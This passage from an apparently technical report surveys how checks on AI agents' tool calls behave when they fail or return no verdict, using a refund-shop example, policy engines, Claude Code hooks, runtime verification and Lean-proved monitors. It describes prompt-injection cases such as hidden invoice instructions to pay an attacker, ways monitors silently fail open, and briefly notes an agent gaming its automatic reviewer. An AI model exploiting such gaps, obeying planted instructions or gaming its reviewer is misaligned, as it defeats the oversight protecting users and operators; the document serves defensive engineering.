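| List of permitted tools | 100% | 0 |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% | 4 |
| Policy and origin checks at the gateway | 84.4% | 20 |
| Permit for the final action | 81.3% | 24 |
| Gateway policy and final permit | 65.6% | 44 |
| CONTINUITY | 0% | 128 |

These are deterministic conformance tests, which show whether a program meets its own specification. They don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. No language model took part, and the test program inserted each fault directly. In every row, the percentage equals the share of combinations that the configuration failed to stop, so all 20 variations of a combination had the same outcome. The 65.6% therefore means the configuration lacked a working defence for 84 of the 128 combinations. Zheng and Yang chose the faults and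 designed the six weaker configurations, which don't reproduce other researchers' systems.

CONTINUITY also completed all 700 harmless tasks, including 300 that used an outside value with a signed release. It referred another 200 tasks for review because they used an outside value without a release.

Zheng and Yang switched off one check at a time to find which faults each check prevents. Three changes each let 24 of the 128 combinations succeed again: removing the records of where values came from, removing the contract checks, and allowing another route to the effect. Removing the check on the starting permission let 16 succeed, removing the check on releases let 12 succeed, and removing either the witnesses or the protection against repetition let 8 succeed. Removing any one of nine other checks let 4 succeed. Removing the rule against growing authority let none succeed, because other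 checks caught the same faults.

Verifying a request took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the full process took 7.17 milliseconds. These times exclude the network, the model, outside policy services and permanent storage. The evidence grows with the number of steps, from about 8 kilobytes for one step to 49 kilobytes for 20 steps. The prototype handles only one kind of permitted change, translating an alias, so a shop that also converts currencies would need another relation and a trusted source of exchange rates.

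### The cost of more context

Giving the checker everything would avoid some of these gaps but expose more private data. A second Google product, which looks for unusual behaviour in agents' records, works only if the company logs the agents' prompts and responses, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026). In the shop, such logs could contain customers' addresses and complaints. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that each further agent in a chain can raise its own privacy concerns, and suggests computing on encrypted data in some cases.

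A model-based judge also has to process the extra text. In a sample log from Google's policy engine, judging one refund used 1,816 input tokens and 43 output tokens. Google's system for detecting unusual behaviour reduces this processing by scanning all traffic with a method that needs less computation and passing only suspicious sessions to a language model. A check that must decide before every payment can use the same approach only if the first scan doesn't miss the cases that matter.

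More context can also make a judge easier to manipulate, because the history may contain e-mails and web pages an attacker wrote. Ray's rewriting test showed how sensitive judges are to added text. A shorter history contains less of this text but may omit a fact the judge needs. OpenAI gives the automatic reviewer in its programming agent Codex a compact transcript and the exact action, so the reviewer may still read tool outputs. OpenAI also monitors whether Codex tries to game the reviewer, and it stops a run after repeated denials.

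For many rules, trusted code can extract the one fact the checker needs. To enforce the refund limit, for example, the refund service can read the day's total, including reservations, from its ledger without sending anyone's order history or e-mails to a model.

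## What to do when a check or an action has no clear result

The refund service can check a refund against the day's total only if it can read the ledger. If the database is down, the service can't determine whether the customer has received 30 euros or 70 today, so the check has an *indeterminate result*. A payment also has an indeterminate result if the service has sent it but can't determine whether the provider accepted it.

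An enforcement point *fails closed* if it blocks a call when the check gives no usable verdict, and *fails open* if it lets the call through. Which is better depends partly on why the result is unclear.

| What happened | Example in the shop | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine errs or lacks data | The ledger doesn't answer | The missing data, or a corrected rule |
| The hook crashes or times out | The script that asks for the check doesn't start | A working hook |
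| The run so far doesn't settle the property | The agent has promised a refund but not yet paid it | Later events |
| A judge is unsure | A classifier can't tell whether an e-mail contains personal data | More information, or a person |
| The call went out, but its outcome is unknown | The connection drops after the service sends a refund | The provider's records |

In the first four cases, the service can still block the call in question. In the fifth, the customer may already have the money.

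### When the policy engine errs

XACML, an access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, has a separate decision for checks with no clear result. Its policy engine returns "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if no policy covers the request, or "Indeterminate" if it can't evaluate the request, for example because of missing data, a network error or division by zero. A newer OASIS draft keeps the same four decisions.

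Version 3.0 of the standard doesn't define what a basic enforcement point does with an "Indeterminate" decision, but it does for two other kinds. A *deny-biased* enforcement point blocks a request unless the decision is "Permit", and a *permit-biased* one allows a request unless the decision is "Deny". Either may first consult another policy engine or resubmit the request.

Read literally, the standard requires a permit-biased enforcement point to allow some requests that the engine has denied. A decision can come with an obligation, such as writing an entry to an audit log, and this kind of enforcement point denies access only if it can carry out the obligation. If the audit log is unavailable, it has to allow the request.

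In XACML, missing data doesn't always lead to "Indeterminate". Unless a rule's author marks a value as required, the engine treats a missing value as an empty list. Suppose the shop has a rule that denies refunds to customers labeled "fraud". If the labels fail to load, the engine checks an empty list, doesn't find "fraud", and the rule doesn't fire.

If a guardrail treated an error in a check as "false", missing evidence could turn into permission through a negation, as Sankar and colleagues point out. For example, "the customer has a fraud label" would come out false, so "the customer has no fraud label" would come out true. LEANGUARD avoids this by keeping errors distinct from "false" and denying the call if any relevant rule produces an error.

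### How an error combines with other verdicts

Most policies contain several rules, and an error in one doesn't always affect the result. Under XACML's *deny-overrides* method, one denial overrides any number of permissions, so the error changes nothing if another rule has denied the refund. If another rule has permitted it, the result depends on what the failed rule could have returned.

A 2008 message on the mailing list of OASIS therefore proposed that an error should carry the effect it might have had. In the notation of a 2011 message on the OASIS list, Ind{P} is an error in a rule that could only have permitted, and Ind{D} is an error in one that could only have denied. The message ranks the results for deny-overrides as

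NotApplicable < Ind{P} < Permit < Ind{D} < Deny,

and the highest result determines the outcome. An Ind{P} next to a "Permit" can't matter, because the erring rule could at most have permitted the refund a second time. An Ind{D} next to a "Permit" does matter, since the erring rule might have blocked the refund.

The engine for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, instead skips any policy that causes an error, decides from the rest and lists the error alongside the decision. The table compares the two with LEANGUARD.

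| Verdict of one rule | Error in another rule | XACML, deny-overrides | Cedar | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The rule could only have allowed | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Allow | The rule could only have denied | Indeterminate | Allow | Deny |
| Deny | Either | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The middle row is the dangerous one because it makes a `forbid` rule fail open. If the shop writes its limit in Cedar as a `forbid` rule that applies when the total would exceed 100 euros, and the total is missing, the rule errs and Cedar skips it. A general `permit` rule for refunds then lets the payment through. The advantage of skipping is that one faulty policy can't block every request in the company.

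The shop can fix this by putting the limit into the `permit` rule, so that a missing total removes the permission and Cedar denies the refund by default. Alternatively, its enforcement point can refuse every call whose decision comes with an error.

In XACML, the enforcement point can't make such distinctions itself. According to a 2012 reply in OASIS's *Some Doubts On Indeterminate Result With 3.0*, the engine uses Ind{P} and Ind{D} only internally and sends a plain "Indeterminate". A permit-biased enforcement point would therefore allow the refund in the middle row.

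The names of combining methods can mislead too. ITU (2013), which adopted XACML 3.0 as a telecommunications recommendation, lists one called *deny-unless-permit*. It never returns "Indeterminate", and it returns "Permit" if any rule does, even if another rule has denied the request or failed, so it is less strict than it sounds. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal semantics for XACML because they found its English description easy to misread.

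Agent frameworks often use simpler methods. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), several hooks can examine a tool call, and the checks stop at the first rejection. This is safe for the rejected call, but a broken hook later in the list goes unnoticed until all the hooks before it approve a call.

### When the hook fails

A policy engine that returns "Indeterminate" is running, but if the hook that should call it crashes, the harness receives nothing from the engine and has to apply its own rule.

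Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that a hook in Claude Code can run before a tool call and block it. Many hooks are programs that report their result through an exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. In Claude Code, 2 blocks the call, but other failures let it go ahead unless the developer has set the hook's `onFailure` field to `"block"`, which requires version 2.1.295 or later.

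| Result of the hook | Usual outcome | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0, no output | No objection | No objection |
| Exit code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any other exit code, no output | Goes ahead, with an error notice | Blocked |
| The program doesn't start | Goes ahead, with an error notice | Blocked |
| Exit code 0, but the output is invalid JSON | Goes ahead, with an error notice | Blocked |
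| Another exit code, but the output is valid JSON | The JSON decides | Blocked |

A hook can give a more detailed decision in JSON, a structured text format. The third row describes a case that programmers can easily get wrong. If a programmer follows the usual convention and ends her script with exit code 1 to mean "no", the script won't stop any forbidden refunds, even though it detects them all.

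The failure in the fourth row can go unnoticed for a long time. *Claude Code Hook Exit 127*, by the software vendor Aident, relays a user's report of a project folder with a space in its name. Because the hook's command didn't put the path in quotation marks, eleven hooks failed to start and missed 6,865 invocations in one session. According to Aident, such a hook can still appear in Claude Code's list of hooks and work correctly when someone runs it by hand. Aident recommends testing a repaired hook with one call that it should allow and one that it should block.

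Claude Code cancels most hooks that run a program or contact a web service after 600 seconds, and hooks that query a model after 30. Under Anthropic's general rule for failures, a call whose hook has timed out would go ahead. Third-party notes in Armadillo's *claude code hooks* confirm this for web services. A developer who relies on `onFailure` should test it with a hook that runs past its time limit. She should also check the hook's type, because Anthropic lists the field only for hooks that run programs or contact web services. If a hook calls a tool on another server and that server isn't connected, the action continues.

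Auto mode, another part of the same product, has the opposite default. Anthropic states that in this mode Claude Code denies some calls because the reviewing model gave no verdict. A hook can normally signal that the agent may retry a denied call, but Claude Code ignores that signal if there was no verdict.

Other developers have chosen to skip failed hooks. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which programming agents improve programs that a hidden evaluator scores. Hooks stop the agents from reading the evaluator's source code. If one of the functions behind a hook raises an error, the system logs the error, skips that function and runs the others. This prevents one faulty rule from disabling them all, but the skipped function's prohibition doesn't apply to that call. If the whole process times out, no function runs. Where the benchmark allows it,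 Ai and colleagues also protect the evaluator by putting it in an isolated service.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific work whose harness also logs a hook's errors and continues, so that a faulty hook doesn't end a long run. This makes sense for hooks that only remind the model of the project's structure. But other hooks in the system look for violations, such as a citation to a claim that doesn't exist, and if one of those hits an error, the violation can get through.

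A hook that fails closed can also cause trouble. yurukusa, who makes a tool for setting up such hooks, warns in *Hook Exit Codes* that a syntax error in a script can produce exit code 2. If the hook applies to all tools, the agent can then no longer read files, edit them or run commands, so it can't repair the script. Someone has to delete the script from outside Claude Code.

### When the run so far does not settle the question

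Sometimes every component works and the answer is still open. Researchers in *runtime verification*, the study of programs that check other programs while they run, have dealt with this since the 2000s. In the three-valued approach of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, the verdict on a property φ after a finite run *u* is

- ⊤ (true) if every continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- ⊥ (false) if no continuation does,
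- ? (inconclusive) otherwise.

For the shop's refund limit, the verdict is inconclusive until a breach happens and false afterwards. It is never true while the agent keeps running, because a breach could still happen. An enforcement point that blocked every call with an inconclusive verdict would block every refund. It should instead check whether the proposed call would make the verdict false, as Ray's gate does.

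The promise that every `pay` is eventually followed by a `confirm` has an inconclusive verdict after every finite run. The same researchers developed a four-valued version, RV-LTL, which splits "inconclusive" according to whether the promise would hold if the run ended now. After a `pay` without a `confirm`, the promise is *presumably false*, and once the `confirm` arrives, it is *presumably true*. These verdicts are too weak a reason to block a call, but they are useful at the end of a session. The shop could have a clerk review every promise that is presumably false when the customer leaves the chat.

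### When a judge is unsure

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a four-valued system that uses the same symbols for a different kind of doubt. In this system, a verdict is marked presumptive when it comes from a heuristic, such as a search for suspicious words. Later events can't overturn the verdict, because all of the system's rules concern the past or the current state.

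Their main example is an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. An aircraft with the protective medical marking may not carry ammunition across the front line. The cargo field in the manifest contains only the word "cargo", and the free text beside it mentions ammunition. Three monitors check each call: one for locations, one for the order and timing of events, and one for the meaning of texts. Each returns one of four verdicts, which the system ranks as

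⊤ ≺ ⊤ₚ ≺ ⊥ₚ ≺ ⊥,

that is, satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The combined verdict is the highest of the three. If two monitors return ⊤ and the search for words returns ⊥ₚ, the result is ⊥ₚ.

The developer then chooses which verdicts block a call. If only ⊥ blocks, the system refers calls with a ⊥ₚ verdict to a person. Under the precautionary setting, both verdicts block. Each decision also lists the monitors that determined it, so an officer can see whether a call was refused because of the aircraft's position or because of a word in the manifest.

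Some rules apply only in certain situations. For example, crossing the front line is lawful in itself, so the location monitor shouldn't report it as a violation, but the rule about ammunition applies only there. Kekatos and colleagues therefore give each rule optional *guards*, conditions that must hold before the rule applies. If a guard is false, the rule's verdict is ⊤, so adding a guard can remove a refusal but never create one.

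In the team's simulations, all nine attacks in each of the two military scenarios succeeded without the system. With all three monitors and the precautionary setting, no attacks succeeded, and the system refused no legitimate runs. When the system ran with a planner that had no information about the rules, about four in five episodes with a refusal still ended in a permitted outcome.

The zero depends on a setting that stops a call on a heuristic's guess, although Kekatos and colleagues stress that a heuristic alone can't produce a definite refusal. The record still shows an officer that the refusal is open to question, but not how likely the guess is to be right, because the word search has no measured error rate. A calibrated judge could supply one, within the limits that Ray's bounds set.

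The four values also don't cover missing data. If an object has no location, every statement about its location counts as false, so a record that doesn't exist yet is never "outside its permitted area". A record whose location failed to load would therefore pass that check too.

### The price of failing closed

Failing closed is the natural choice for a security check, but its cost grows with the length of the task. If each check independently has a 2% chance of giving no verdict, the probability that a task with 50 calls meets at least one such check is

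1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

An agent that gave up at the first one would fail most of its long tasks without having done anything wrong.

The 2% is an assumption, but such errors do occur. In the τ²-bench runs of Sankar and colleagues, LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the adapter that supplies its facts. That is just under 1% of the 7,720 decisions on calls in those runs. At this rate, more than a third of 50-call tasks would have at least one fault if faults were independent.

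Whether missing verdicts occur independently makes a large difference. The same 2% could come from a ledger that is down for 29 minutes every day. Most tasks would then run with no missing verdicts, and those that run during the outage would fail repeatedly.

Failing open would let all of these tasks continue. If the shop's agent requests 1,000 refunds a day, 20 of them would go out unchecked, and most would probably be legitimate. This estimate assumes the failures are unrelated to the requests. Someone who can make the check fail, for instance by overloading it, can choose which refunds go unchecked, and the shop can then no longer estimate the damage from the 2% failure rate. If the check fails closed, the same person can only stop the shop from paying refunds, which still harms the shop, but the shop notices it the same day.

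### Retry, review, substitute or vary the rule

When a check returns no verdict, the simplest alternative to blocking or allowing the action is to run the check again. This is harmless because a check has no effect outside the system. If failures are independent, a single retry lowers the chance of a missing verdict from 2% to 0.04%, and the share of 50-call tasks with at least one missing verdict from 64% to about 2%. Retrying a second later does not help during an outage.

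The agent can also retry with a different call. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that can return feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter, so that the agent can revise its call up to a fixed number of times. After that, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, sending them the full history. The guardrails repaired 19.9% of the agents' failures and wrongly interfered in 0.5% of cases. The failures were mistakes in the agents' calls, so these figures don't show how well the method handles a broken check.

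The agent needs to know what kind of failure occurred. In LEANGUARD's tests, one small Qwen model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when refusals didn't name the violated rule, and 144 blocked calls for 104 actions when they did. Likewise, if the ledger is down and an agent learns only that its refund "failed", it may keep rewriting a call that was correct from the start.

Human review works well when the judge's verdict is uncertain, because a person can read the e-mail and decide. It is less useful when data is missing. If the ledger is down, the clerk doesn't know the day's total either, unless she can look it up with the payment provider. Reviewers also tire, and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns that people who must approve the same operations in every session end up approving everything automatically. At 20 questions a day, the shop's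 clerk might still read each one, but a company with a hundred times as many would need a narrower rule for which questions go to a reviewer.

Replacing a denied call with a safer one lets the task continue in a reduced form. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search in Lean that looks for a small change to a denied call and proves that the policy allows the changed call. For example, if a customer has used 60 of 100 budgeted units and the agent asks for 70, the search can propose 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. The search found a permitted change for 88 of 252 calls that LEANGUARD had denied because of their arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change was to send the refund to the original payment method.

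The search has only been run on recorded denials, so its effect on a working agent is unknown. It also needs the same facts as the check. Without the day's total, it can't prove that any amount is within the limit. A substitute that doesn't depend on the missing fact still works, such as saving the refund as a request that the service will check once the ledger is back.

Finally, the rule can depend on whether the effect can be undone. If a check gives no verdict, the shop's agent might still save a draft reply, which a clerk can delete, but hold any refunds. Reads of confidential data should also be blocked when the check gives no verdict, even if they look harmless, because disclosing the data to the agent can't be undone.

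Blocking an action can also have irreversible effects. If a customer cancels her order an hour before the parcel leaves and the check fails closed, it blocks the cancellation and the parcel ships. In the evacuation example, urgent casualties have to leave within the hour, and a casualty may die if the check blocks the flight until someone repairs a database. For such actions, the operator needs a second way to get a verdict, such as asking an officer who has access to the original clearances.

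### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose the refund service asks the provider to refund 40 euros to a customer, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The request may never have reached the provider, the provider may have declined it, or the provider may have accepted it and the reply was lost. The service can't tell which happened, because it receives no reply in any of these cases. If it sends the refund again after the provider accepted the first one, the customer gets 80 euros, and if it gives up when the request never arrived, she gets nothing.

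An *idempotency key*, like the one AID-Guard sends with each attempt, makes the retry safe. The name comes from mathematics, where an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. For a refund, the steps are:

1. The service creates a key for the refund and saves it to disk with the request.
2. It sends the request together with the key.
3. The provider pays the refund and stores the key with the result.
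4. If no reply arrives, the service sends the same request with the same key.
5. The provider finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again. If it doesn't find the key, the first request never arrived, and it pays now.

The service has to save the key before it sends the request. If it kept the key only in memory and crashed after sending, it would create a new key after the restart, and the provider would treat the retry as a separate refund. The same happens if the agent is told only that the refund "failed" and makes a new tool call. The tool should therefore report the outcome as unknown, and the service should refuse a second call for the same refund until it has determined the outcome of the first. The provider must also keep the key for as long as a retry is possible. If it deletes keys after a day, a retry two days later can pay the refund twice.

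A key prevents duplicates, but the verdict may be out of date by the time the service retries. If the first request never arrived, the retry is the first real payment, and the manager may have withdrawn her approval in the meantime. The service should repeat the check before it sends the request again. If the verdict is now "deny", the service should only ask the provider what happened to the first request.

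The amount stays reserved until the service gets the answer. LEANGUARD also records a reservation before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the reservation, including any quota the call has used, and doesn't retry automatically.

*Reconciliation* means comparing the shop's records with the provider's until every unknown outcome is confirmed as a success or a failure. Suppose a customer has received 30 euros today and another payment of 40 euros is unresolved, so the service refuses a new refund of 35 euros. The refusal was right if the provider's records show the 40-euro payment, but if that payment definitely failed, the service can issue the 35-euro refund.

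When the provider's records show no payment, the request may still be waiting in a queue. If the service releases the reservation too early, the provider may accept the old refund after the service has paid a new one. The service can therefore release the reservation only once the provider confirms that it will no longer accept the request. Until then, the reservation reduces the customer's limit every day, so the shop needs a deadline after which a clerk calls the provider.

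Some tools offer neither keys nor records to consult. If an e-mail service doesn't report whether it has sent a message, the shop must risk either sending it twice or not sending it at all. A second copy of a delivery notice does little harm, so the agent can try again. If the e-mail contains a voucher code, the shop can put the same single-use code in both copies so the customer can redeem it only once.

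## How the guarantees are proved and tested

By now the shop may have a refund service that checks every call, reserves amounts and copes with lost replies. Its payment provider, or an auditor, still has only the shop's word for this. Anyone who wants to verify the refund guarantee has four questions to answer, and they call for different evidence:

1. **Is the policy right?** People have to review the rules. Programs can help by searching for call sequences that the rules wrongly allow or block.
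2. **Does the decision code implement the policy?** A machine-checked proof can answer this for every input.
3. **Does the deployment meet the proof's assumptions?** This takes inspection of the installation and tests of the running system.
4. **Is the tested version the one that is running?** Signed logs and hardware attestation provide evidence on this.

Proving that a guarantee holds doesn't show that it is the right guarantee. For example, a proof that the service never pays more than 100 euros a day remains valid even if the limit should have been 80.

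### Reviewing the policy

Sankar and colleagues used a language-model tool to draft LEANGUARD's rules from the written policies of τ²-bench, then corrected the drafts by hand. The 45 rules take up 583 lines of Lean, short enough for a person to read in full. The proofs take these rules as given, so they wouldn't reveal a mistake in the translation. Two of the rules are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and they alone stopped 164 calls.

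The read-only policy for DTap had a larger side effect. Although the decision code enforced it correctly, the policy prevented agents from registering patients, and most later calls in the medical tasks then failed because the patient didn't exist. Such cases make up half of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed only without the monitor.

A policy can also go wrong when someone changes it. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study permissions that an agent uses up. In the shop, their main example could look like this. A customer may receive one voucher and one replacement kettle, and the monitor charges each request to the first permission on its list that fits. A manager then widens the first permission so that it covers either a voucher or a replacement:

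| | First permission | Second permission | Replacement, then voucher | Two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | One voucher | One replacement | Allowed | Blocked |
| After | One voucher or replacement | One replacement | Voucher blocked | Allowed |

The replacement now uses up the first permission, leaving nothing for the voucher. Although the manager only added a permission, the new policy blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. Checking requests one at a time wouldn't reveal either problem.

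Shivakumar and colleagues treat safety separately from *client preservation*. Safety means that no forbidden effect occurs, and client preservation means that a new policy admits every sequence of calls the old one admitted. To certify preservation, their system, Agenra, looks for a relation between the old and new usage counters. Whenever the old policy can count a call against a permission, the new one must be able to do so too, and the counters must remain related afterwards. By induction, the new policy then admits every sequence the old one did, whatever its length. Lean checks the proposed relation, so nobody has to trust the program that proposed it.

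The team wrote 51 revisions to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every sequence and none of the other 30. But a certificate does not show that a revision is safe. In one case, a revision preserved every sequence but also let an agent send a report twice instead of once.

When Agenra finds no certificate, it can search through all sequences up to a chosen length, using a list of possible tool results. If it finds a violation, it reports the sequence that leads to it. Otherwise it returns one of four verdicts:

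- *Bounded safe* means that it found no violation and at least one useful completion.
- *Vacuous* means that it found no violation but no useful completion either, as with a refund tool that refuses everyone.
- *Unsupported* means that it can't analyse this kind of policy.
- *Inconclusive* means that it ran out of time or budget, or hit an error.

Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that a completed search covers every state the model can reach within the chosen sequence length. The proof does not cover longer sequences or tool results missing from the list.

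None of these methods can find a requirement that nobody wrote down. In the report example, the agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice. A rule requires the text to come from a function that removes private fields but doesn't restrict what goes into that function, so an attacker's text could pass through it and reach Alice in place of the report. One more rule closes this gap and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps, but a person had to notice the gap to write it.

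### Comparing the agent with one that ignores injections

Listing everything an agent may disclose takes a lot of work, and the list changes with each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposes a method that needs no such list. It covers *plan-then-execute* agents, in which a trusted planner fixes the tool calls before the model reads any untrusted text.

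The method compares two agents that run the same plan under the same monitor. The real agent's model may follow instructions in an e-mail or web page, while the *reference agent*'s model never does. A *leak* is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but observes different results because the user's secrets differ. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever it has a leak for a pair of secrets, the reference agent also has a leak for that pair.

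An assistant might send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If a planted instruction makes it send the calendar, this doesn't violate the definition, because the attacker could have got the same information with an ordinary request. If the instruction makes it also send a password reset code, this violates the definition, because no e-mail makes the reference agent send the code.

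A refutation is a leak that the reference agent cannot reproduce, which gives the developer a concrete test. To check whether the reset code leaks, the developer would run the assistant twice with the same e-mail and two different codes, and compare the outgoing messages. Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. These agents are mathematical models, so a developer still has to try the counterexamples on the real agent.

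The main positive result concerns a *fence*, a rule for when the monitor withdraws tools. If the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never grants them back, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who observes the contents and order of messages. Withdrawing them after the read is too late, because the model may already have followed the injection. The theorem also requires that each injection be a single call and that the moment at which the model follows it not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.

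Dongol lists seven assumptions about the deployment, including complete mediation. Three of the others are that a refused call has no effect the attacker can observe, that a new session clears everything the model retains, and that outsiders can't write to the sources the plan trusts, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

The definition doesn't limit how much one run can reveal. Suppose the reference agent reads a guess from the attacker and replies whether it matches a secret number, while an injection makes the real agent send the number itself. The definition accepts this disclosure because, for any two numbers, a suitable guess to the reference agent could have told them apart, even though each run of that agent reveals only one yes or no. Dongol points out that limiting what one run reveals requires a stricter version, in which the reference agent's inputs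 don't depend on the secrets.

A companion paper, Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, applies the comparison to what an agent does. An agent has *relative integrity* if the reference agent could also produce its actions, given the same trusted inputs and some content from the attacker. The example is an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest e-mail:

| Instruction hidden in the invoice | Verdict | Reason |
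|---|---|---|
| Change the payee to Mallory | Accepted | An invoice that names Mallory as payee has the same result |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | Rejected | No invoice makes the reference agent pay twice |
| Delete Bob's e-mail afterwards | Rejected | The reference agent never deletes anything for this task |

The first verdict would be of little help to Bob. It attributes the fault to the plan, which relies on the invoice for the payee, and the method doesn't evaluate plans. Likewise, an agent that takes the refund account from a customer's e-mail could have relative integrity and still break the shop's rule.

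An agent can also pass both comparisons if its leak matches one run of the reference agent and its actions match another. Dongol therefore defines *relative robustness*, which requires the same runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. In a model of a support desk, an injection that made the model accept any customer passed the two separate comparisons but failed the combined one.

The shop can't use the method as it stands, because its model chooses each call while it works. Without a fixed plan, there is no reference agent to compare it with.

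### From a proposed call to an admitted call in LEANGUARD

Once the policy is settled, the question is whether the code applies it correctly. In LEANGUARD, a call passes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** The host program intercepts the model's call before it reaches the tool. The model never writes rules, proofs or records of approval.
2. **Snapshot.** An adapter reads the backend, validates the arguments and derives the facts that the rules need. It also stores a fingerprint of the state on which the decision depends.
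3. **Admission.** Compiled Lean code evaluates the rules against these facts and the history of earlier calls.
4. **Dispatch.** If the verdict is "allow", the host records a reservation and then runs the tool.
5. **Outcome.** The host records success, failure or an unknown result, which later decisions take into account.

The proof is mainly about the third stage. Rules can refer to the past through three operators: `PREVIOUS` for the last relevant event, `ONCE` for an earlier event, and `SINCE` for a condition that has held since some event. Code for these operators is easy to get wrong, for instance by using an event about another order as the last event about this one.

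Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of the rules a second time, in a Lean library for temporal logic, independently of the code that evaluates them. They proved that for every history, the code returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the logical definition. They then extended the proof to the complete decision, including error handling, to show that if LEANGUARD returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy's logical definition.

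Lean checks these proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so checking them doesn't delay tool calls. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on a nonstandard axiom or on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Without this check, a developer could mistake an unfinished proof for a complete one.

The theorem doesn't cover the adapter or the conversion of a conversation into a record of consent. All 72 adapter faults in the τ²-bench runs came from the precision of prices. Consent records also caused errors, because a language model stood in for the screen on which a customer would confirm an action. The researchers audited 88 episodes that their judge had flagged, and in some of them this model had generated a wrong confirmation. Lean had proved only that an unused confirmation existed, not that the customer gave it.

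### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

Agenra also runs compiled Lean code before every tool call. Python code translates the policy, passes calls to the Lean core and runs the tools. Shivakumar and colleagues list the support for each of their claims together with the assumptions that remain:

| Claim | Support | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A revised policy keeps every old sequence of calls | Certificates checked in Lean and extended to the full monitor | A fresh task, one call at a time, and the same tool results under both policies |
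| An argument comes from the declared tool | Proof that the deployed check matches its definition | A complete record of dependencies, and tools that do what they claim |
| The running monitor respects the rules and permissions | Proofs for selected parts of the deployed code | Correct basic comparisons and lookups, and complete mediation |
| Private data doesn't reach outsiders | Proof for the supported operations | Correct labels, complete dependencies and reliable removal of private fields |
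| The bounded search covers its model | Proof about the search program | A model that includes every possible tool result and reviewer action |
| Formulas for an automatic solver describe a restricted monitor | A proof on paper, with parts checked in Lean | A correct translation into formulas |

Every row also depends on the Python layer and on the tools. In one experiment, the researchers registered a batch tool without declaring all of its effects. The Lean core applied the policy correctly to this false description, so the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

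### A theorem with its assumptions marked

The central theorem of *Alignment Contracts* is short enough to state in full. A contract *C* consists of a scope, lists of allowed and forbidden effects, budgets, and rules about who may receive which data. An event *e* is *admissible* after a history τ, written Adm(*e*, τ, *C*), if it passes five tests, each of which a program can compute:

- its target is within the scope;
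- the contract allows this kind of effect;
- the contract doesn't forbid it;
- for every resource *r* with a budget *B*(*r*), cost_*r*(*e*) + Σ cost_*r*(*e*′) ≤ *B*(*r*), where the sum runs over all events *e*′ in τ;
- every declared flow of data goes to a permitted recipient.

A history τ satisfies the contract *C*, written τ ⊨ *C*, if each event in it was admissible after the events before it. The monitor goes through a sequence *P* of proposed events in order, keeps each one that is admissible after those it has already kept, and drops the rest. Run_*C*(*P*) is the sequence it keeps.

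**Theorem (enforcement soundness).** For every finite sequence *P* of proposed events, Run_*C*(*P*) ⊨ *C*.

David and colleagues prove this by induction on the length of *P*. If there are no proposals, the history is empty and satisfies the contract. They then assume that the events kept so far satisfy it. If the monitor refuses the next proposal, the history stays the same. If it allows the proposal, the event was admissible after exactly this history, so the longer history satisfies the contract too.

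Nothing in the proof restricts *P*, so the proposals may come from a hostile model. But the theorem is about a mathematical sequence. To conclude that real effects satisfy the contract, an engineer needs four assumptions:

- **A1: correct events.** Every real effect of the covered kinds appears as an event with the right target, type and cost.
- **A2: mediation.** Every such event reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and a refused effect can't happen.
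- **A3: declared flows.** The event lists every disclosure that the contract is meant to control.
- **A4: an intact monitor.** The running program computes Run_*C*, and nobody can tamper with it.

The refund limit fits this form if the shop treats each customer's allowance for a given day as a resource with a budget of 100. A refund tool that silently adds 5 euros of postage violates A1, and a script that contacts the payment provider directly violates A2. The theorem also assumes that the monitor handles proposals one at a time. If two refunds arrive together, the monitor must put them in order and count the first before deciding on the second.

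Meeting A1 can determine where the monitor has to be placed. In an example from David and colleagues, an agent testing a client's website may read pages but not submit data. At an operating-system hook, the connection is already encrypted, so a monitor there can't distinguish reading from submitting. The monitor must therefore intercept the request before encryption or at a proxy that can read it. In the same example, a permitted page redirects the agent to an out-of-scope domain. The monitor refuses the second request if the tool presents it as a new event instead of following the redirect on its own.

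The proof is easy because the monitor, by definition, keeps only admissible events. Nearly all the engineering is in A1 to A4. The paper develops the contract language, not an enforcement system, so it leaves A1 to A4 to whoever deploys a monitor. The contract is also part of the trusted computing base.

Examining tools before installation can't replace this work. David and colleagues show that no program can determine, for every tool written in a general programming language, whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect, because such a program could also solve the halting problem.

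### Conformance, fault injection and ablation

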